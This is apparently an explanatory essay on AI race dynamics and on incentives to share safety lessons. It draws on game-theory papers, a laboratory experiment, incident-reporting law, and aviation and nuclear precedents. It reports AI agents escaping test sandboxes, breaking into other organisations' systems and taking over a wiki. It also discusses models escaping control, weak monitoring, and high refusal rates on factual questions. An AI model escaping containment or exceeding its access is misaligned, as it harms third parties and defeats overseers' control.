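### When higher risk makes firms slow down

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Tan. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

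Suppose that a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%, that safety research moves at half of full speed, and that firms discount the future at 30% a year. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 20% a year, and a dollar of current yearly profit is worth 1/(0.30 + risk − 0.20), where risk is the hazard rate of a disaster. If both slow to the pace of safety research, profits grow by only 10% a year but there is no risk, so the same dollar is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10) = $5.

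| Yearly risk while ahead of safety research | Value if both race | Value if both keep pace with safety | Which outcomes are stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing |
| 15% | 4.0 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5.0 | Pacing, but not racing |

The boundaries are at 10% and 20%. Below 10%, both firms prefer the race. Between 10% and 20%, both would prefer to slow down together, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above 20%, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, because the extra growth no longer makes up for the extra risk. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries. If that research moved at 80% of full speed, the boundaries would be 4% and 8%.

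The disaster hits both firms equally in both models, so shared harm alone can't explain Tan's result. The models differ in what a firm can achieve by holding back. In Tan's, holding back doesn't lower the chance of catastrophe, because the rival deploys anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that slows down reduces the danger at once and safety research catches up, and the rival can see this and slow down too. Being second also hurts a firm less in their model, because the follower keeps earning profits.

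Even when the danger is high, the firms in the model keep racing if capabilities are so far ahead of safety research that waiting for it to catch up would take too long. The model also has only two firms, and both know exactly how far safety research has progressed. Real developers disagree about that, and a third company could ignore any understanding between the first two.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm could speed up for months before its rival noticed. In the same example, with a yearly risk of 15%, pacing can survive even if firms hide their progress for up to about three years. At 11%, where they have less to lose from a race, the limit is about six months. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that evaluators inside the companies, such as those Amodei proposed, could help by revealing progress before release.

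### Why each firm wants to stop second

But faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models two firms that can never restart development once they stop. The danger comes from development and ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm could immediately see when the other stopped, and each knew the other was rational, they would stop before the race went too far.

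Waiting together becomes difficult when a firm notices its rival's stop only after a delay and suspects that the rival may never stop. In one example, disaster strikes after a year on average if development continues. Each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it to race forever. The table shows the value of each course of action per dollar of current yearly profit.

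| Average time to detect a stop | Stop now, if a rational rival does too | Continue until the rival's stop is visible | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

If a firm needs three years to detect that its rival has stopped, an agreement to stop on the same day can hold, because waiting for proof takes too long. If detection takes one year, the agreement collapses, because each firm would do better to carry on secretly until it saw the other stop. Stopping first isn't worthwhile either, so both race until disaster strikes. If detection takes three months, stopping first is better than racing forever, because a rational rival would quickly follow. But each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, and the chance that two rational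 firms race forever could be as high as 56%.

Faster detection does this kind of harm only when trust is very low. With these numbers, the harm disappears once each firm thinks there is more than about a 12% chance that its rival is rational.

The two papers differ on detection mainly because a firm can resume development in only one of them. If a firm can resume, it can respond to a rival's cheating by racing again, so quick detection discourages cheating. If stopping is permanent, the firm that stops first cannot make that threat, and quick detection means the other firm loses less by waiting for proof. Real pauses in training, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, are usually reversible, so the September paper is probably the better guide to them. The July paper fits steps that are hard to reverse, such as dismantling a data centre.

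The July paper also describes a case in which higher risk prolongs the race. If existing models stayed dangerous forever after development stopped, a firm already facing a high risk would have little future profit to protect. It would stop only if further development made the danger grow quickly enough. In the September paper, existing models can also remain dangerous during a pause, but only until safety research catches up, so pausing is still useful.

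### How people behave in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on people recruited online. They analysed the decisions of 338 participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

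A winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but they weren't. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. The rules of the game may explain part of this. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. A player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the race and score about 99 points on average, with a 10% chance of a setback even in the riskiest group. Some risk-taking was therefore attractive in every group.

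Players responded more clearly to their rivals' choices. Among those who had just chosen Safe and were tied in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis ignored players' first moves. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate was that a larger lead raised the odds of choosing Unsafe. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and they caution that the results don't establish cause and effect.

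The experiment also doesn't test Tan's argument, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Every group faced a rival and the same prize, so the results can't show how people would have behaved without a race. (The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, gave Han funding.)

Replacing the participants with AI agents would not solve these problems. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and found that a model could recite the rules well but lose track of who was ahead. Rewording the game could also change the model's choices.

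### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers have written the possibility of a race into their safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

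The size of that contribution depends on the danger. If a rival's model already gives attackers all the help they need to write malware, a second model with the same fault adds little risk. But suppose the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, and each of two models has an independent 10% chance of doing so. Relaxing the safeguards on the second then raises the chance of at least one escape from 10% to 19%, nearly as large an increase as the first model caused.

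Such a clause might still encourage restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, firms can keep to a safe pace because each knows that if it sped up, the other would start racing too. But the threat works only if companies would rather avoid a race and can tell accurately what their rivals are doing. A company that wrongly believed a rival had dropped its safeguards might relax its own, which could trigger the same clause in a third company's policy.

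## Who pays for safety lessons, and how can they be shared?

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its own model pays for the tests that exposed it and for any damage the flaw has done. If it publishes what it learned, every other developer can use the lesson for free. A published safety lesson is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and it is impractical to exclude anyone. Private companies usually produce too few public goods.

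### Too little learning and too little sharing

Suppose five developers have models with the same possible flaw. A test that reveals the flaw costs 6, and knowing about it would save each developer 4. The test would save them 20 in total, but they will learn too little if each decides alone, because no developer will pay 6 to save 4.

Now suppose the test costs only 3. One developer runs it, for a net gain of 1. Sharing the result would save the other four 16 in total, but it would cost the developer 2 in legal fees, investigations and bad publicity. The developer therefore keeps the result to itself, and the problem this time is too little sharing.

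Solving the second problem can bring back the first. If the law forces the developer to publish what it finds, testing is worth 4 − 3 − 2 = −1 to the developer, so it doesn't test and nobody learns anything.

| Arrangement, when the test costs 3 | Finder's gain if it tests | Others' gain if it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 1 | 0 | Finder tests and says nothing |
| Compulsory publication | −1 | 16 | Nobody tests |
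| Compulsory sharing in confidence, which costs the finder 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 | Finder tests and shares |
| Publication, with each of the others paying the finder 1 | 3 | 12 | Finder tests and shares |

Even in the third row, each developer would rather have another one run the test, so they may each wait for another to go first, in a war of attrition. In this example, compulsory publication works only if disclosure costs the finder less than 1.

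### What disclosure cost in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Such incidents can be expensive to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found a fourth while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and developers. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as severe.

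The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, the day after Anthropic's disclosure (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In October the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

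Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal EU investigations could follow in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The maximum fine for a company with yearly sales of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its questions.

These consequences come from the incidents as well as from disclosing them, and regulators should investigate break-ins. OpenAI couldn't count on its incident staying secret, because Hugging Face had already announced that it had been attacked. But a company that had a similar incident and kept quiet would have avoided all of these consequences. When KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier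 developers that had publicly disclosed such failures. Meta has since disclosed one. KQED points out that the developers that hadn't disclosed any failures may still have had some to report.

Disclosure can also help rivals. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to supply the missing material. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that withholding this material makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

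A company may also control whether an outside review appears at all. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used Anthropic's internal version of its risk report to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Because of examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report would probably have been too confident in that monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

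### Laws that require incident reports

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. The public can't obtain these reports through records requests, and the state may redact them before passing them to legislators and the governor (CalMatters (2025)). From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information.

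Confidentiality makes reporting less risky for the developer, but it also limits what rivals learn. An incident reported in February 2027 might not appear in a summary until 2028, and the summary might leave out the details another company would need to find the same fault in its own systems.

The law also did not cover the best-known incident of its first year, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. A state official told legislators at an August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The reporting rules cover a short list of harms and exclude what happens during safety evaluations. This exclusion protects developers that test dangerous abilities on purpose, but it leaves out some of the incidents that others could learn the most from. The chair of the hearing committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Earlier,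 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this (Fortune, 2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has filed a report on a separate incident, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies three gaps. Nobody has shown that the agents did measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied. The duty to report begins only when a model goes on the market, but the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never released. Outside researchers,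 not OpenAI or the regulator, discovered the wiki takeover.

That last gap points to the main objection to compulsory reports, which is that a company that looks harder for failures finds more to report. A penalty for concealment only partly solves this. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company 2 units, and a concealed incident has a 25% chance of being discovered. A penalty above 2/0.25 = 8 units makes reporting the better choice. But a company that never searched its transcripts has nothing to conceal, so the law would also have to require companies to search.

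### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

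The US aviation regulator set up a programme the following year to collect reports of such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 the system has been run by NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA removes identifying details from the reports and circulates the lessons to the industry. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

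People have since filed more than two million reports, so the protection evidently persuades many people to report problems. Its effect on safety is harder to isolate. A joint industry-regulator team, which also used voluntarily shared data, calculated that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but better aircraft and new rules contributed to this. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

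The closest equivalent in AI is an outside evaluator that several rivals trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. But the companies still set many of the terms. When METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI limited them to events in an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity earlier. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

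Confidential evidence also makes it harder to develop safety standards. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop them while relying on opaque judgment. Aviation avoids much of this problem because NASA publishes what went wrong without identifying who made the mistake. But AI has so few frontier developers that describing an incident in useful detail would often identify the company.

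### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and escaped serious damage. Engineers at its manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send clearer instructions to its other customers, but it did not. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same error, and part of the core melted.

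By the end of 1979, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It analyses unusual events and sends the lessons to every plant. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities inspects each plant and grades it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the heads of all the utilities at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer uses them when it sets premiums. A utility that ignores a lesson therefore loses money and standing among its peers.

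A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. The government regulator also tightened its rules in those years, so INPO can't take all the credit. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO's private pressure worked partly because the regulator backed it. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The plant's management changed only after the regulator learned that operators were sleeping on duty and closed the plant in 1987.

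The utilities cooperated mainly because another accident anywhere could have led the government to close every reactor, which is what the title of Rees's book refers to. They also sold electricity in separate regions, so they could help each other without losing customers. The investigations that followed the July incidents suggest that frontier developers may also be exposed to each other's accidents to some extent, but they compete for the same customers.

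AI developers can exchange safety information confidentially through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A member that learns of a new way to get around safeguards can warn the others without telling attackers. The main objection is that outsiders can't tell how much the members share or whether they act on what they learn. The Forum also doesn't inspect and grade its members, as INPO does with US nuclear plants, so it depends more than INPO on what members choose to reveal.

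### When do competitors gain by pooling what they learn?

*Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) models firms whose technology improves with use, such as makers of warehouse robots. Each firm decides how many units to deploy in the first period, and data from those units makes the technology more productive in the second. Firms can pool their data or keep it to themselves. They can't scrap deployed units.

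Pooling data affects early deployment in two ways. A firm has a reason to deploy more units, because a rival's data will make each of them more productive later. But it also has a reason to deploy fewer and free-ride, because those data leave it less to learn from its own units.

A simple case shows when each effect is stronger. Suppose there are two firms, prices are fixed and nobody can add units later. A unit earns 1 in the first period and

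1 + 2(1 − e^(−kN))

in the second, where N is the number of units whose data the firm can use and k is the speed of learning. Productivity can therefore triple at most. Deploying x units costs 0.018x², and the discount factor is 0.9. If the firms keep their data separate, N is x for each. If they pool, N is 2x.

When firms start to pool their safety lessons, the value of an extra unit of early deployment changes in proportion to 1 − kx. Pooling therefore raises early deployment when kx is below 1, that is, when a firm on its own would learn less than 63% of what there is to know.

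| Speed of learning | Share a firm would learn alone | Units per firm, separate data | Units per firm, pooled data | Best number for both firms, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (k = 0.004) | 27% | 77 | 86 | 98 |
| Fast (k = 0.018) | 86% | 110 | 104 | 106 |

Pooling data leads the firms to deploy more when learning is slow, but less when it is fast, because each then relies on the other. In both cases they deploy fewer units than would be best for them jointly, because neither considers how much its data help the other. Tong and Manea prove that this holds generally when prices are fixed, and that pooling still leaves the firms better off than keeping their data separate. Subsidising early deployment would then help.

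Pooling may hurt the firms if they compete for customers, because both become more productive and sell more, which lowers the price. Suppose pooling raises output by 50%. If the price falls by 20%, the industry's revenue rises to 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times its earlier level, and the firms will agree to pool. If the price falls by 40%, revenue drops to 0.9 times that level, and they won't. This comparison is exact only when the number of units is fixed.

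Tong and Manea also solved the full model numerically for three kinds of market. Where extra output hardly lowered the price, pooling slightly reduced early deployment, but the firms still gained from it. Where extra output made the price collapse, pooling would have raised early deployment, but the firms would not have agreed to it. They conclude that a blanket requirement to share data would be a mistake.

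Their model is about productivity, and safety lessons may be easier to share. Knowing how to prevent an accident doesn't necessarily help a rival win customers, and a rival's accident can bring regulatory scrutiny to every company. But the redactions in METR's assessment show how hard it can be to separate the two kinds of knowledge. Evidence of how much AI is speeding up a company's research is important for judging risk, but may also show competitors how to speed up theirs.

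### Testing a rival's model

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

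This arrangement addresses both failures. Each company gets results from tests it didn't have to design, created by people who don't share its blind spots, and can use them to fix its model. Neither has to pay the other, because each gets something in return.

But the exercise covered models already on sale, so the lessons came too late to influence their release. Testing an unreleased model would be more useful but would show a competitor what was coming. Two companies that test each other regularly might also go easy on each other to avoid a harsh report in return. The relationship can be fragile too. The month the results appeared, news broke that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, although Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. A neutral tester avoids some of these problems, and SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows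 that such a tester can find a fault early enough for the developer to fix it before release.

### Payment, protection and liability

In the example with five developers, the finder would test and publish if each of the others paid it 1. A government could pay instead, since the public benefits too. The price is hard to set because nobody knows what a lesson is worth before someone has found it, and paying for reports of failures could reward the companies with the worst systems. Paying for the search regardless of the result avoids these problems but gives the searcher less reason to be thorough.

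Protecting developers from punishment costs the government less. A rule like the one for pilots could waive fines for developers that promptly report an unintentional incident and its cause. But a pilot who reports a mistake has usually harmed nobody, whereas the AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Waiving the fine in such a case would also weaken the developer's reason to prevent another incident. A compromise would waive penalties for reported near misses and only reduce them for reported incidents that harm others.

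Liability addresses the first failure, too little learning. If a developer has to compensate the people its model harms, it saves more by finding a flaw early. Suppose this raises the value of the lesson to the finder from 4 to 7. Testing is then worth 7 − 3 − 2 = 2 even if the finder must publish. But publishing a flaw can help people sue the developer. If that raises the cost of disclosure from 2 to 5, testing is worth −1 again. Liability also can't fully cover the largest disasters, since a company can't pay more than it has, as in Tan's model of a global catastrophe.

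American law reduces this conflict in two ways. Federal courts generally do not allow a claimant to use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, so a company can fix a fault without appearing to admit liability. After a plane crash, claimants also can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. They can still sue using other evidence, and the board publishes its findings on the cause for every airline to read. The same rule for AI would let a developer help investigators explain a failure without their report being used as evidence against it in a lawsuit for damages.
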